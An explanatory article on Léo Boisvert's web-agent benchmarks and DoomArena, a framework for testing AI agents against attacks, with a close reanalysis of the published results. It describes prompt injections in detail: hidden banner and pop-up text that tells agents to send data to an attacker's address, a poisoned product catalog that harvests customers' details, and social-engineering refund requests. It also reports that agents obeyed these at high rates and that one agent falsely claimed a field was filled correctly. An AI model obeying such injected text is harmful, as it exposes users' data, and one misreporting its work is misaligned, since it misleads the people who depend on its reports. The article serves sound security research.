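# Léo Boisvert and DoomArena, a framework for testing the security of AI agents

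## Léo Boisvert and the web agent benchmarks of 2024

Léo Boisvert is a doctoral researcher in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal and at Mila, Quebec's institute for artificial intelligence. He studies AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, and how attackers can turn them against their users. He shares first authorship of DoomArena, a framework for testing the security of AI agents released in April 2025, with five others. DoomArena relies in part on software that Boisvert and his colleagues had worked on the year before, when it was still unclear whether agents could do office work at all.

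The University of British Columbia's *Doom Arena* (2025), a notice for an online talk Boisvert gave that October, lists AI security and web agents as his specialties and mentions a column at Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster. Much of his research comes out of ServiceNow, a company whose software large organizations use to handle IT requests, equipment orders and similar tasks. The company's page for a workshop paper he wrote with Puri and others lists him as a visiting researcher in Montreal. His earlier work was on machine learning for constraint programming, and his profile at the Mila institute, *Léo Boisvert*, includes a paper on teaching a solver which value to try first when it searches for a solution to a combinatorial problem.

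### Web agents and prompt injection

A web agent is an AI agent that works through a web browser. It runs in a loop, which *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with an agent that has to upvote a forum post. The software around the model first sends it an observation containing the user's request, the open tabs, and a description of the current page in which every element has an identifier. The upvote button's identifier is 169. The model replies with an action, `click("169")`, usually after some written reasoning. The software turns this into a real click, the page changes, and the model receives a new observation. If the click fails, perhaps because a menu covers the button, the next observation includes the error message and the model can try something else.

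Many web agents read a page's accessibility tree instead of seeing the page as an image. The tree is a text outline of the headings, links, buttons and form fields, and it exists so that screen readers can read pages aloud to blind users. It is attractive for agents because it is short. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared it on ServiceNow's pages with HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. The HTML took up about 57,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, and the accessibility tree fewer than 7,000. The tree can also hold text that a sighted person never sees, such as a label attached to an image, which makes it a convenient place to hide something.

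The user's request and the contents of the page reach the model in the same prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers, and an attacker wants it to end every reply with a fact about penguins. Typing the demand into the chat is a direct injection. Putting it in a product review that the agent reads while helping another customer is an indirect injection, and that customer has done nothing to cause it. If the injected text requested the customer's home address instead, the result would be a data leak. *Attack What Matters*, a ServiceNow case study of such attacks on one of the company's own products, attributes the weakness to models' inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

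### WorkArena and WorkArena++

The benchmarks that Boisvert worked on in 2024 did not deal with any of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and the existing ones for web agents used mostly toy pages and consumer websites. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) instead uses office software, with 33 tasks that run on real instances of the ServiceNow platform. The tasks cover elementary operations, such as sorting a list, filling in a form, ordering a laptop from a catalog or reading a number off a chart. Varying the values in each task gives 19,912 variants in all. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 42.7% of the tasks it tried. No agent managed to filter a list. ServiceNow's filter is a non-standard widget behind a hidden menu, which is awkward for a model to use but fairly simple for a person.

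Boisvert's share of the work on WorkArena is unclear. The preprint lists him seventh of twelve authors, but the paper's page in the proceedings of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, lists Drouin and eight others but not Boisvert.

Boisvert's leading role is much clearer in the sequel, *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), which lists him and Megh Thakkar as equal first authors. *WorkArena++* appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024, another leading conference. It chains the elementary operations into whole jobs that an office worker would recognize. It has 341 of these workflows, each in two versions, which makes 682 tasks.

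The two versions differ in how the agent learns what to do. The original WorkArena counts as level 1, or L1. At L2 the user's message spells out the steps: go to this list, filter it by this tag, delete the duplicates. At L3 the user merely asks the agent to complete a task, and the browser shows a ticket, the form through which an IT department hands out work. The ticket gives the particulars. The rules for the job are in an article in the company's knowledge base, which the agent has to find, read and remember. The workflows fall into five groups by the skill they mainly test:

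| Skill | Workflows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | Schedule change requests so that none overlap and those with the highest impact come first |
| Information retrieval | 39 | Find the item that is lowest in stock on a chart and reorder it |
| Data-driven decisions and reasoning | 156 | Pick the investments with the highest total return within a budget |
| Memorization | 28 | Create a new employee's account, order a laptop and assign it to them |
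| Recognizing impossible tasks | 52 | Report that a form has no such field as the one the user wants filled in |

In one task, the agent acts as an IT worker who has to restock supplies. At L3, it must open the ticket, read a dashboard to find every item whose stock is below a threshold, order enough of each from the catalog to reach the required minimum, and close the ticket, with no partial credit.

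Each elementary operation comes with two pieces of code, an oracle and a validator. The oracle is a human-written script that completes the operation by controlling the browser. The validator inspects ServiceNow's database and the open page, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. To build a workflow, Boisvert and colleagues run the oracles one after another, and validate either each step in turn or the final state of the database. They can extend a workflow by adding another operation. The oracles also show that a task is possible, and no human or model has to judge the outcome. The software creates a new user account for each run and deletes it at the end, so that one agent's changes to the display do not affect the next. For visual variety, the interface uses the colors of one of ten invented companies, such as Charlie's Cookies.

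While an oracle runs, the software can also record every page and the action that followed. Boisvert and colleagues offered these recordings, called traces, as material for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind. Generating thousands of traces takes little effort. Boisvert's later research looks at what an attacker can do by tampering with traces.

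The models of mid-2024 solved almost none of the new tasks. Boisvert and colleagues tested them on a standard selection of 235 tasks per level, with up to 50 steps for each task. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral solved none. GPT-4o solved 3.0% at L2, or 3.8% when it also received screenshots, and most of those successes were memorization tasks. At L3 every model scored zero. In one failure, an agent replaced the correct serial number with a cost center, then wrote that it had filled in the serial number successfully. Another agent ordered an iPad case instead of iPad Minis. In an L3 run, the agent mistook its ticket for a record of finished work and started closing it.

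Fifteen volunteers attempted tasks from the same benchmark after a 15-minute video and 15 minutes of practice. On a set of 98 task instances, half L2 and half L3, they succeeded 93.9% of the time. GPT-4o completed 2.1% of the L2 tasks in that set and none of the L3 tasks. The volunteers had some small advantages. Eleven of them had worked for ServiceNow at some point, they had no limit on the number of actions, and when several forgot to save their tickets, the organizers reminded the whole room. These advantages cannot plausibly explain a gap of 90 points. Nearly half of the volunteers said they were using the product for the first time, and the models failed L3 tasks well before the step of saving a ticket.

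### BrowserGym and AgentLab

Any such score measures a model together with the software that shows it pages and carries out its actions. In 2024 each benchmark came with its own version of that software, so an agent written for one would not run on another. BrowserGym is an attempt to fix this. Drouin and colleagues first released it alongside WorkArena, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues extended it in December 2024 to cover six well-known benchmarks. Boisvert is one of seven "core contributors" on the December paper, which has twenty authors.

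BrowserGym standardizes what a web agent observes and how it acts. Every observation includes the chat or goal, the open tabs, the page as HTML and as an accessibility tree, a screenshot, and any error from the last action. The agent's designer decides which of these to use. The agent can act by writing raw Python code, which is flexible but means running untrusted code, or by choosing from a fixed set of commands for clicking, typing, scrolling, sending the user a message and so on. Adding a task means writing one function that opens the starting page and returns the goal, and another that checks after every action whether the agent has succeeded.

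AgentLab is the companion tool for running experiments. It launches many tasks in parallel (up to 20 on a laptop), restarts the ones that crash, and logs software versions so others can repeat the work. A viewer lets a researcher step through a run and see the page, the prompt and the action at each point. AgentLab also includes a ready-made agent, GenericAgent, that works with any model.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used these tools to run GenericAgent with six models on the six benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on most of them, though GPT-4o beat it on tasks that depend on images, by 26.7% to 21.0%. On WorkArena++ L2, where no model had passed 4% that summer, Claude solved 39.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 8.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that Claude did so well because Anthropic had trained this version specifically to use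 a computer. GPT-4o's score had also more than doubled since the first study, and they suggest that the public benchmark tasks may have entered its training data. At L3, Claude succeeded once in 235 attempts (0.4%). The zeros for the other models are not new measurements, because the researchers reused earlier results or skipped the runs to save money.

### Scores since 2024

All of those models are now old, and the most recent published scores on the two benchmarks appear to date from April 2026. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 79.7% of L1 tasks and 41.6% of L2 tasks. Enomoto and colleagues tested only L1, where OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 67.0%.

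| Who did the tasks | Source | L1 (%) | L2 (%) | L3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | Boisvert and colleagues | 42.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues | 56.4 | 39.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.1, reading HTML | Enomoto and colleagues | 73.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Lù and Reddy | 79.7 | 41.6 | – |
| Human volunteers | Boisvert and colleagues | – | 93.9 | 93.9 |

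The L2 scores are hard to compare over time because Lù and Reddy used 185 tasks, where the earlier studies used 235, and capped the number of tokens. Agents may therefore have improved over the year and a half even though the column doesn't show it. The page format also makes a large difference. GPT-5.1 scores 73.3% when it reads the HTML but 55.8% when it reads the accessibility tree. Enomoto and colleagues found that most of the weaker models did worse with HTML, getting lost in the longer text and trying to click on elements that did not exist. The accessibility tree was a sensible default in 2024, but it now lowers the strongest models' scores on these tasks.

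Lù and Reddy also found some support for training on traces. They fine-tuned a small open model on 2,322 successful runs by Gemini 3 Pro on other websites. The small model's L1 score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, although it had never trained on ServiceNow's pages. Its L2 score rose from 2.2% to only 9.7%.

Results for newer models come from a different benchmark, *WebArena-Pro*, from November 2026. OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, 62.3%. The best GenericAgent configuration scored 30.3%. The GenericAgent configurations ran different models from the two leaders, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the surrounding software, but it is a reason to suspect that GenericAgent's scores understate what current web agents can do.

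### An honest world

WorkArena and WorkArena++ contain no malicious users or deceptive pages. To succeed at L3, an agent has to treat text it finds on a page as instructions. That is correct here, since the ticket is the agent's assignment and the knowledge base article contains company policy. But an indirect injection also reaches an agent through text on a page, and an agent that followed every instruction it found would lose no points for doing so, because the benchmark contains no instruction it should refuse.

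Boisvert and colleagues state that their work does not assess safety or robustness against malicious behavior, call this an important barrier to real use, and list security tasks as future work. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that prompt injection could make agents leak company information or approve unwanted transactions, and that wide use of agents would give criminals a strong financial motive to look for such weaknesses. They cite one earlier effort, ST-WebAgentBench, which checks whether web agents comply with an organization's policies and safety requirements, but they consider resilience to malicious interactions underexplored.

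Claude's jump at L2 made security more pressing, since an agent that fails at nearly everything is of little use to an attacker. ServiceNow's *Securing AI for the enterprise*, which sets out the company's research plans in this area, opens by citing Claude's performance on the company's own benchmark as a sign that workplace agents have arrived. BrowserGym already provided much of what was needed to test them. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues pointed out that a security benchmark in BrowserGym's format could evaluate every existing web agent without changes to the agents' code. Four months later, DoomArena plugged into BrowserGym to do that.

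## How DoomArena works

DoomArena adds an attacker to test environments that had none. The tasks and their scoring stay the same, but the attacker controls something the agent encounters while working, such as an advertisement or a customer's message, and uses it to try to make the agent do something else.

### The case against fixed lists of prompts

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal et al., 2025) begins with the weaknesses of existing safety tests. Many of these are lists of prewritten malicious requests. AgentHarm, for instance, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm. Such a list can show whether an agent refuses a bad request from its user, but not what the agent does when a harmless request leads it, several steps later, to a page that an attacker has tampered with.

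The risks that matter also depend on where an agent works. An agent inside a company's closed system may never read text from outsiders, so the main worry is a dishonest employee. A shopping agent may have an honest user but still read product descriptions written by strangers, so a single security score for both agents would mislead at least one of their owners. Red teaming, in which people try to break a system by hand, can take these differences into account. But *DoomArena*, an article by the AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI development, says that red teaming works for well-known attacks but doesn't measure risk systematically and continuously.

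The DoomArena paper includes a chart of reported vulnerabilities in AI agents to show that the danger is growing. The chart is weak evidence, though the case for DoomArena doesn't depend on it. Boisvert and colleagues compiled it with Anthropic's Claude, checked the sources that Claude cited, and extended the trend through 2025 by linear regression. Several of the ten sources are pages from companies that sell security products. Judging by their titles, at least two of the ten are about AI systems that break into other software, not about people hijacking AI agents.

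*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark at the 2026 ICML conference, later provided better support. In it, Jain, Hartmann and Li used language models to attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could read the agent's earlier replies and change its approach each round. When the researchers scored only the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have rated nearly every agent as safe.

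DoomArena can run an attacker that adapts to what the agent does, but its first web tests used banners and pop-ups with fixed text. These tests still go beyond a list of prompts because the agent comes across the banners and pop-ups in the middle of a task.

### The loop and the threat model

A test run in DoomArena is a loop between a user, an agent and an environment. The user assigns a task, the agent acts, and the environment responds. The environment may be a website, a computer desktop or a set of software tools backed by a database. Malicious content can enter this loop at several points, and the tester chooses which ones in advance by writing a threat model.

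A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. In the banner attack, the attacker has bought advertising space on a website. They control the banner, including its hidden text label, but not the rest of the page or the user's request. They want the agent to visit their web address and hand over any sensitive information it has seen. The limits on the attacker's control matter as much as the goal, because if a test lets the attacker rewrite everything the agent reads, most agents will probably fail it, and that failure would be weak evidence of how they handle the attacks they face in practice.

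According to the AI Alliance article, any of the three parties, including the agent, may be malicious, but the attacks in the 2025 paper come only through the user or the environment. The article lists agents with backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that an attacker has trained into the model, as future work.

### A worked example

One environment DoomArena supports is τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls software tools to look up orders, change bookings or issue refunds. A tester might want to know whether a customer can talk the shop's agent into a refund they are not entitled to.

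τ-bench provides the task, such as exchanging an item in an earlier order, and the checker, which is the code that decides whether the agent completed the task. DoomArena does not change the task or the checker.

The threat model is a dishonest customer who controls only their own messages and wants an unearned refund. The tester writes this as an attack config with three entries. The first is the attackable component, here the user. The second is the attack, which the tester normally picks from a library; this one uses social engineering. The third is the success filter, code that detects whether the attacker got what they wanted, in this case by checking for a call to the refund tool. The AI Alliance article mentions one more setting, which controls when the attack takes place.

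The tester then runs the agent in an attack gateway, which wraps around the original environment. Such environments usually follow a convention called Gymnasium and offer two functions. `reset()` starts a new task and returns the agent's first observation. `step()` carries out an action and returns the next observation. The gateway replaces both functions with its own versions. At each step, it gets content from the attack by calling `get_next_attack()`, places it in the component named in the config, and then continues running the original environment. In this example, the content becomes the customer's next message, which the agent receives like any other.

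The agent may then refuse, ask for an order number or issue the refund. After it acts, the success filter checks whether the refund tool has run, while τ-bench's own checker evaluates the exchange. The two results are separate, so a run can end in four ways. Boisvert and colleagues use the term "stealth rate" for the share of tasks where the agent does its job and the attack also succeeds. These cases are worrying because a user who got what they asked for has little reason to look further. When the attacker is a dishonest customer, the victim is the shop, and its owner likewise has little reason to look further.

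The simplest attack returns the same text at every step, and another works through a prepared sequence. A more complex option is a general attacker agent, a language model that writes its own attacks. The tester describes in plain words the style of attack and the harm to aim for, and can add a list of the target's tools and transcripts of earlier failed and successful attempts. An optional jailbreak prompt is meant to stop the attacking model from following its usual safety rules. Giving the attacker the tool list assumes that real attackers would know the target's tools, so that assumption belongs in the threat model too.

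Success filters determine what an attack success rate means, so they deserve as much attention as the attacks. The filter for web agents checks whether the browser has reached the attacker's address, but not whether it sent any private information there. The introductory notebook in ServiceNow's *DoomArena* (2025), the project's code repository, uses an even cruder filter. In the notebook, the reader attacks a small flight-search agent on behalf of an activist who wants people to take the train, and the filter looks for the word "train" in the agent's answer. An agent that warned its user about a suspicious notice recommending trains would count as hijacked. This is fine for a tutorial, and testers can use a language model as the filter when simple rules are inadequate, but readers of any DoomArena result should find out which filter was used.

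### From a dishonest customer to a poisoned catalog

The same shop faces another threat. The customer may be honest while an attacker controls the product catalog. The agent looks up an item, and the catalog returns a false notice that makes the customer's name and ZIP code a condition for seeing the details. If the agent complies, its next query delivers the customer's personal information to the attacker. To test this, the tester edits the config:

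| Part of the test | Malicious user | Malicious catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable component | User | Catalog |
| Attack | Social engineering | Information stealing |
| Success filter | Agent issued a refund | Attacker obtained the user's information |
| Tasks and checker | From τ-bench | Same |
| Agent | The shop's agent | Same |
| Gateway | τ-bench gateway | Same |

All three entries of the config change, but each is a single short line. The agent and the benchmark need no new code. The gateway stays the same only because its developers had already built it to insert content in both places. *AI agents, meet your doom*, a ServiceNow blog post by Bansal, Boisvert and colleagues, gives the same condition, that any element of the loop is open to attack if the gateway supports it.

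Boisvert and colleagues show two such configs side by side, with attack success rates of 2.7% and 39.1%, to illustrate how much a small edit can reveal. The caption places both in the airline setting, but in the full results the first rate comes from airline tasks and the second from retail tasks. The two agents also used different prompting strategies. The threat model may therefore not account for the whole gap.

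### Guardrails

A tester can also add a guardrail, a separate model or filter that reads the messages and judges whether they contain an attack. If it detects one, the agent aborts and the task counts as failed. DoomArena comes with two guardrails. Llama Guard, a small classifier from Meta, sorts unsafe messages into 14 categories, but the researchers chose to flag only one, the abuse of code interpreters. The second guardrail is GPT-4o with instructions to look for unsafe conversations and explain its decision. It is more flexible than Llama Guard but slower, and every check costs money.

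The rule about aborting strongly affects the scores. If a malicious banner appears on every page, a guardrail that always catches it reduces both the attack success rate and the task success rate under attack to zero. A useless guardrail that flags everything would get the same two scores. To tell them apart, the tester has to run the tasks without attacks and see how many the agent still completes. AI Alliance calls aborting heavy-handed and suggests filters that remove the malicious element so that the agent can continue. This seems right for ordinary use, since anyone able to place an advertisement could otherwise stop the agent from working.

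### What the design costs

Boisvert and colleagues designed DoomArena to be plug-in, configurable and modular. Each of these principles has a drawback that the paper mentions only in passing or not at all.

DoomArena is a "plug-in" framework in the sense that it adds security tests to an existing benchmark. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues say on the *DoomArena* project page that this requires no changes to the benchmark's code, but someone still has to write a gateway for each new environment. The ServiceNow repository consists of a small core library and separate packages for τ-bench, BrowserGym, an email agent and OSWorld, a test environment in which agents operate a whole computer. Writing a gateway can take little work. A sketch of the OSWorld gateway, which plants a poisoned file among the user's documents, is about a dozen lines long. The BrowserGym gateway covers several web benchmarks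 and also works with AgentLab.

Because DoomArena is configurable, testers spend less effort on programming and more on deciding which threats to test. Once a gateway supports a component, switching threat models is easy, and supporting a new component may take only a few more lines of code. The paper's example adds poisoned product reviews to the BrowserGym gateway. But the sample code writes the attack into a page element with a particular name, so a site with a different layout would need different code. More importantly, DoomArena cannot detect threats that the tester forgot. If nobody lists product reviews as attackable, an agent can get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to poisoned reviews.

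Of DoomArena's principles, modularity holds up least well in the details. It means keeping attacks separate from environments, so that a tester can write an attack once and use it everywhere. Success filters are an exception, as the paper acknowledges, because a refund and a visit to a web address leave different traces. The attacks are often tied to an environment too. The pop-up's hidden text imitates the way AgentLab displays an accessibility tree, and it shows the agent a command in BrowserGym's format. A customer service agent in τ-bench has no browser, so it could not carry out that command. The tester could reuse the general idea or have the attacker agent write a new version, but the text would have to change. An attack that fits its target closely is likely to work better but be harder to use elsewhere.

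### Comparison with other test suites

The paper compares DoomArena with six other projects on six criteria: whether the project tests agents, supports several attacks, supports several threat models, plugs into outside benchmarks, keeps attacks separate from tasks, and is "stateful". A stateful test runs over many steps, in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

| Project | Agents | Stateful | Several attacks | Plug-in | Several threat models | Modular |
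|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeArena | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AgentHarm | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| BrowserART | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AgentDojo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PyRIT | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DoomArena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these projects test something different from what DoomArena tests. SafeArena has 250 harmful tasks and 250 safe ones on four websites, and measures whether a web agent carries out the harmful ones. BrowserART tests agents on 100 harmful behaviors, and its developers found that models which refuse a request in conversation often carry it out when they control a browser. In both, the threat is a malicious user. ST-WebAgentBench tests whether agents comply with policies. PyRIT is a tool for attacking generative AI systems in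 general and was not built around agents.

AgentDojo is DoomArena's closest competitor. It tests agents that use tools, inserts attacks while they work, and lets researchers add their own tasks and attacks. Boisvert and colleagues object that its tasks exist only inside AgentDojo, whereas AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already use τ-bench and WebArena to measure what their agents can do. This is a reasonable advantage to claim, because a company that already runs τ-bench can use DoomArena to measure security and usefulness on the same tasks.

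Only DoomArena meets all six criteria in the paper's table, but its authors chose the criteria, and the last three are DoomArena's own design principles under slightly different names. No rival gets credit for two of them. Another framework might well have come out ahead if the table had compared the number of ready-made attacks, the strength of those attacks or the ease of comparing results between laboratories. The yes-or-no marks also hide differences of degree, and the categories are loose, since the paper cites the BrowserART study as an example of both static and stateful benchmarks. The table is best read as a list of what DoomArena was designed to do. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes DoomArena in much the same terms as its authors do, but that description is not a test of how well the software works.

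### Why it is a framework

DoomArena supplies parts for building security benchmarks and lets users choose the environment, attack and success filter. They can therefore add attacks that were unknown in 2025 without starting over. Boisvert and colleagues state that DoomArena is not itself a benchmark. A benchmark such as WorkArena++ lets laboratories test different models and compare the results.

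An agent has no single DoomArena score, because its attack success rate depends on the config. Two teams could test the same agent and correctly report very different rates if one used a weak attack and a strict filter and the other used a strong attack and a lenient filter. Comparing agents requires using the same config for each.

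## What the 2025 tests found about agents and defenses

Boisvert and colleagues tried DoomArena mainly on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models are now old, so the results describe the agents of early 2025. Many of the attacks worked, and in some web tests they worked almost every time.

The researchers also conclude that no agent is best on both security and usefulness, that simultaneous attacks often strengthen each other, and that a general language model is a better guardrail than a specialized safety classifier. They repeat these conclusions in the abstract of the version published at COLM 2025, a conference on language models, but the data in the April 2025 preprint only partly support them.

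### The four measures

For each run, the researchers record whether the attacker reached their goal and whether the agent did what the user asked. The attack success rate is the share of tasks where the attacker reached their goal. The task success rate is the share where the agent did what the user asked, and the researchers measure it with and without an attack. The stealth rate is the share where both happened in the same run.

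When Claude was tested with a poisoned product catalog, the attack succeeded in 39.1% of runs. Claude completed its task in 48.4% of runs, compared with 67.2% without an attack. In 18.0% of runs, the attack succeeded and Claude also completed the task. Subtracting this stealth rate from task success leaves 30.4% of runs in which Claude did its job and leaked nothing. The paper doesn't report this figure, but a shop owner would probably care about it more than the other four.

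### Customer service agents

The τ-bench tests used 50 airline tasks, such as cancellations and trip changes, and 115 retail tasks, such as exchanges, each run three times. In the airline tests, a dishonest customer tried to get compensation certificates or upgrades. Sample messages on the project page range from a polite request for a $200 certificate to a mock software command followed by gibberish. In the retail tests, the researchers poisoned the catalog to try to extract an honest customer's name and ZIP code. A third set of tests combined a dishonest customer with a poisoned catalog.

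| Test | Model | Attack success (%) | Task success, no attack (%) | Task success, attack (%) | Stealth rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, dishonest customer | GPT-4o | 29.3 | 47.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11.0 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| Retail, poisoned catalog | GPT-4o | 34.8 | 51.3 | 39.1 | 14.8 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
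| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 | 67.2 | 48.4 | 18.0 |
| Retail, both | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 43.4 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 69.2 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5 | 64.1 | 12.6 | 9.4 |

The catalog attack is the most likely to go unnoticed. With GPT-4o and Claude, more than 40% of the successful leaks occurred in runs where the customer also got what they asked for.

The paper gives Claude's 2.7% in the airline test a margin of ±0.2 points, but 2.7% of 150 runs is only four successful attacks, and the ordinary sampling error is about 1.3 points. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o in that test is far too large for this to matter, but some of the smaller gaps are less certain than they look.

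### Web and desktop agents

The researchers tested web agents on 114 tasks on a Reddit clone and 192 on an online shop, all from WebArena, one of the benchmarks that BrowserGym covers. The agents read only the accessibility tree, so they saw the hidden text in an advertisement but not its image.

The banner's hidden text was disguised as mandatory safety rules. It instructed the agent to register with a "central authority" by opening a web address, and to include in that address any sensitive information it had seen. The pop-up showed human visitors a bland notice about their account. Its hidden text instructed agents to verify their identity at a "security desk" and included a sample of the reasoning an obedient agent would write before opening the attacker's page.

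| Attack success (%) | Reddit: banner | Reddit: pop-up | Reddit: both | Shop: banner | Shop: pop-up | Shop: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 35.4 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 25.0 | 71.3 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 | 88.5 | 96.4 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 97.4 |

The banner results are good evidence that an agent's vulnerability depends on the environment it works in. The same attack on the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 80.7% of the time on the Reddit clone and 35.4% in the shop. This comparison is cleaner than the paper's contrast between 2.7% and 39.1% for Claude.

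The attack success rate doesn't measure whether pop-ups kept agents from completing their assigned tasks. In the shop, Claude ignored the pop-up's instructions in 57% of tasks but completed none of its assigned tasks, compared with 24.0% when there was no attack. The other two agents also completed no tasks when a pop-up was present, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agents from working would have succeeded.

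The project page also reports a test on OSWorld, where the agents look at screenshots. The attack, from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025), adds a clickable pop-up to the agent's screen. In the original experiments, agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups didn't help. DoomArena's version succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.9% against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

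Boisvert and colleagues don't give the number of OSWorld tasks. Most of the percentages would fit about 35, although the 78.6% does not. If there were about 35, GPT-4o completed two tasks without the attack and one with it, and the attack also succeeded in that one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 13.9% of tasks without the attack and 8.6% with it. The difference in attack success between the two models is large enough to take seriously even with so few tasks, but the task success figures are too small to support much of a conclusion.

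### What counts as success on the web

The web success filter checks only for a visit to the attacker's address, so the WebArena results support only limited conclusions. *FocusAgent* (2025), a later paper that Boisvert co-wrote, describes the same attacks and counts one as successful once the agent issues the command to visit that address.

This matters most for the pop-up because its sample command contains only an address, while the banner asks for sensitive information. An agent that copied the command exactly would have sent the attacker nothing about the user. The highest rates in the table, those above 90%, therefore show how often agents obeyed the attacker and can't be read as rates of data theft. Obedience is still serious, since the attacker's page could hold further instructions. The catalog attack's success rate is closer to a measure of actual harm because its success filter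 checks whether the attacker obtained the customer's information.

*RedTeamCUA*, a study of attacks on computer-using agents, measures how often agents attempt the attacker's tasks separately from how often they complete them. Its agents attempted up to 92.5% of the tasks but often lacked the skill to finish them. DoomArena's web figures are closer to an attempt rate than a completion rate.

A related objection is that the agents were too weak for the tests to show vulnerability. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) says a 17% attack success rate for GPT-4o is not evidence of vulnerability, because the model couldn't complete the task even without an attack. DoomArena's web agents were also weak, completing 12% to 26% of their tasks without an attack. But opening a web address takes a single command, which they could clearly carry out, so their weakness doesn't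 account for their following the attacker's instruction to do so.

The attacks may also assume too much about what an attacker knows. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests of prompt injection in web agents for using unrealistic scenarios or giving the attacker too much power. DoomArena's attacker realistically only buys advertising space, but the pop-up's hidden text fits AgentLab and BrowserGym exactly. Both tools are public, so someone targeting an AgentLab agent could learn how to write such text. An advertiser targeting any agent that visits the page could not tailor the text so closely and would probably succeed less often.

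### Security against usefulness

Boisvert and colleagues find no Pareto dominant agent, meaning one that is at least as good as every rival on every measure and better on at least one. They conclude that a company choosing an agent has to trade security against usefulness.

Their first example is the airline test, where Claude was far more secure but GPT-4o completed more tasks when there was no attack (47.3% to 44.0%). That difference is five runs out of 150, less than the paper's error margin of four points. Under attack, Claude completed more tasks than GPT-4o, so overall these results favor Claude as an airline agent.

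In the retail test with both attacks, Claude had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o (39.5% against 70.8%) and a higher task success rate without an attack (64.1% against 43.4%). GPT-4o finished slightly more tasks under attack, but the difference is again small enough to be due to chance. On the Reddit clone, Claude had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o in all three tests and completed more tasks without an attack. The paper counts the Reddit results in favor of its claim because Claude was "very vulnerable" there, but GPT-4o did worse, and dominance depends on how the agents compare with each other.

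GPT-4o had a lower attack success rate than Claude in only three of the nine tests. In two of these, the poisoned catalog and the shop banner, the gap was about five percentage points or less, which is within sampling error. On the project page, Boisvert and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more susceptible than Claude to malicious catalogs, although their table shows a slightly lower attack success rate for GPT-4o. In the third test, a shop with both a banner and a pop-up, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 97.4% against Claude. That gap is probably real, but GPT-4o was still highly vulnerable.

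The claim is literally true, since no agent won every test, but the results don't show much of a trade-off between the two leading models. GPT-4o mini's results are better evidence of one. Poisoned-catalog attacks succeeded less than half as often against it as against Claude, but it completed fewer than a third as many tasks without an attack. Even this trade-off may be partly illusory, because a weak agent may fail before it reaches the point where the attack could work.

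### Attacks in combination

Two attacks will usually succeed more often than one simply because the attacker has two chances. To show that they reinforce each other, the combined rate has to exceed what two independent attacks would achieve. If one succeeds with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Applied to the WebArena results, this gives:

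| Site and model | Expected if independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Reddit, GPT-4o mini | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| Reddit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| Shop, GPT-4o | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Shop, GPT-4o mini | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| Shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 | 97.4 |

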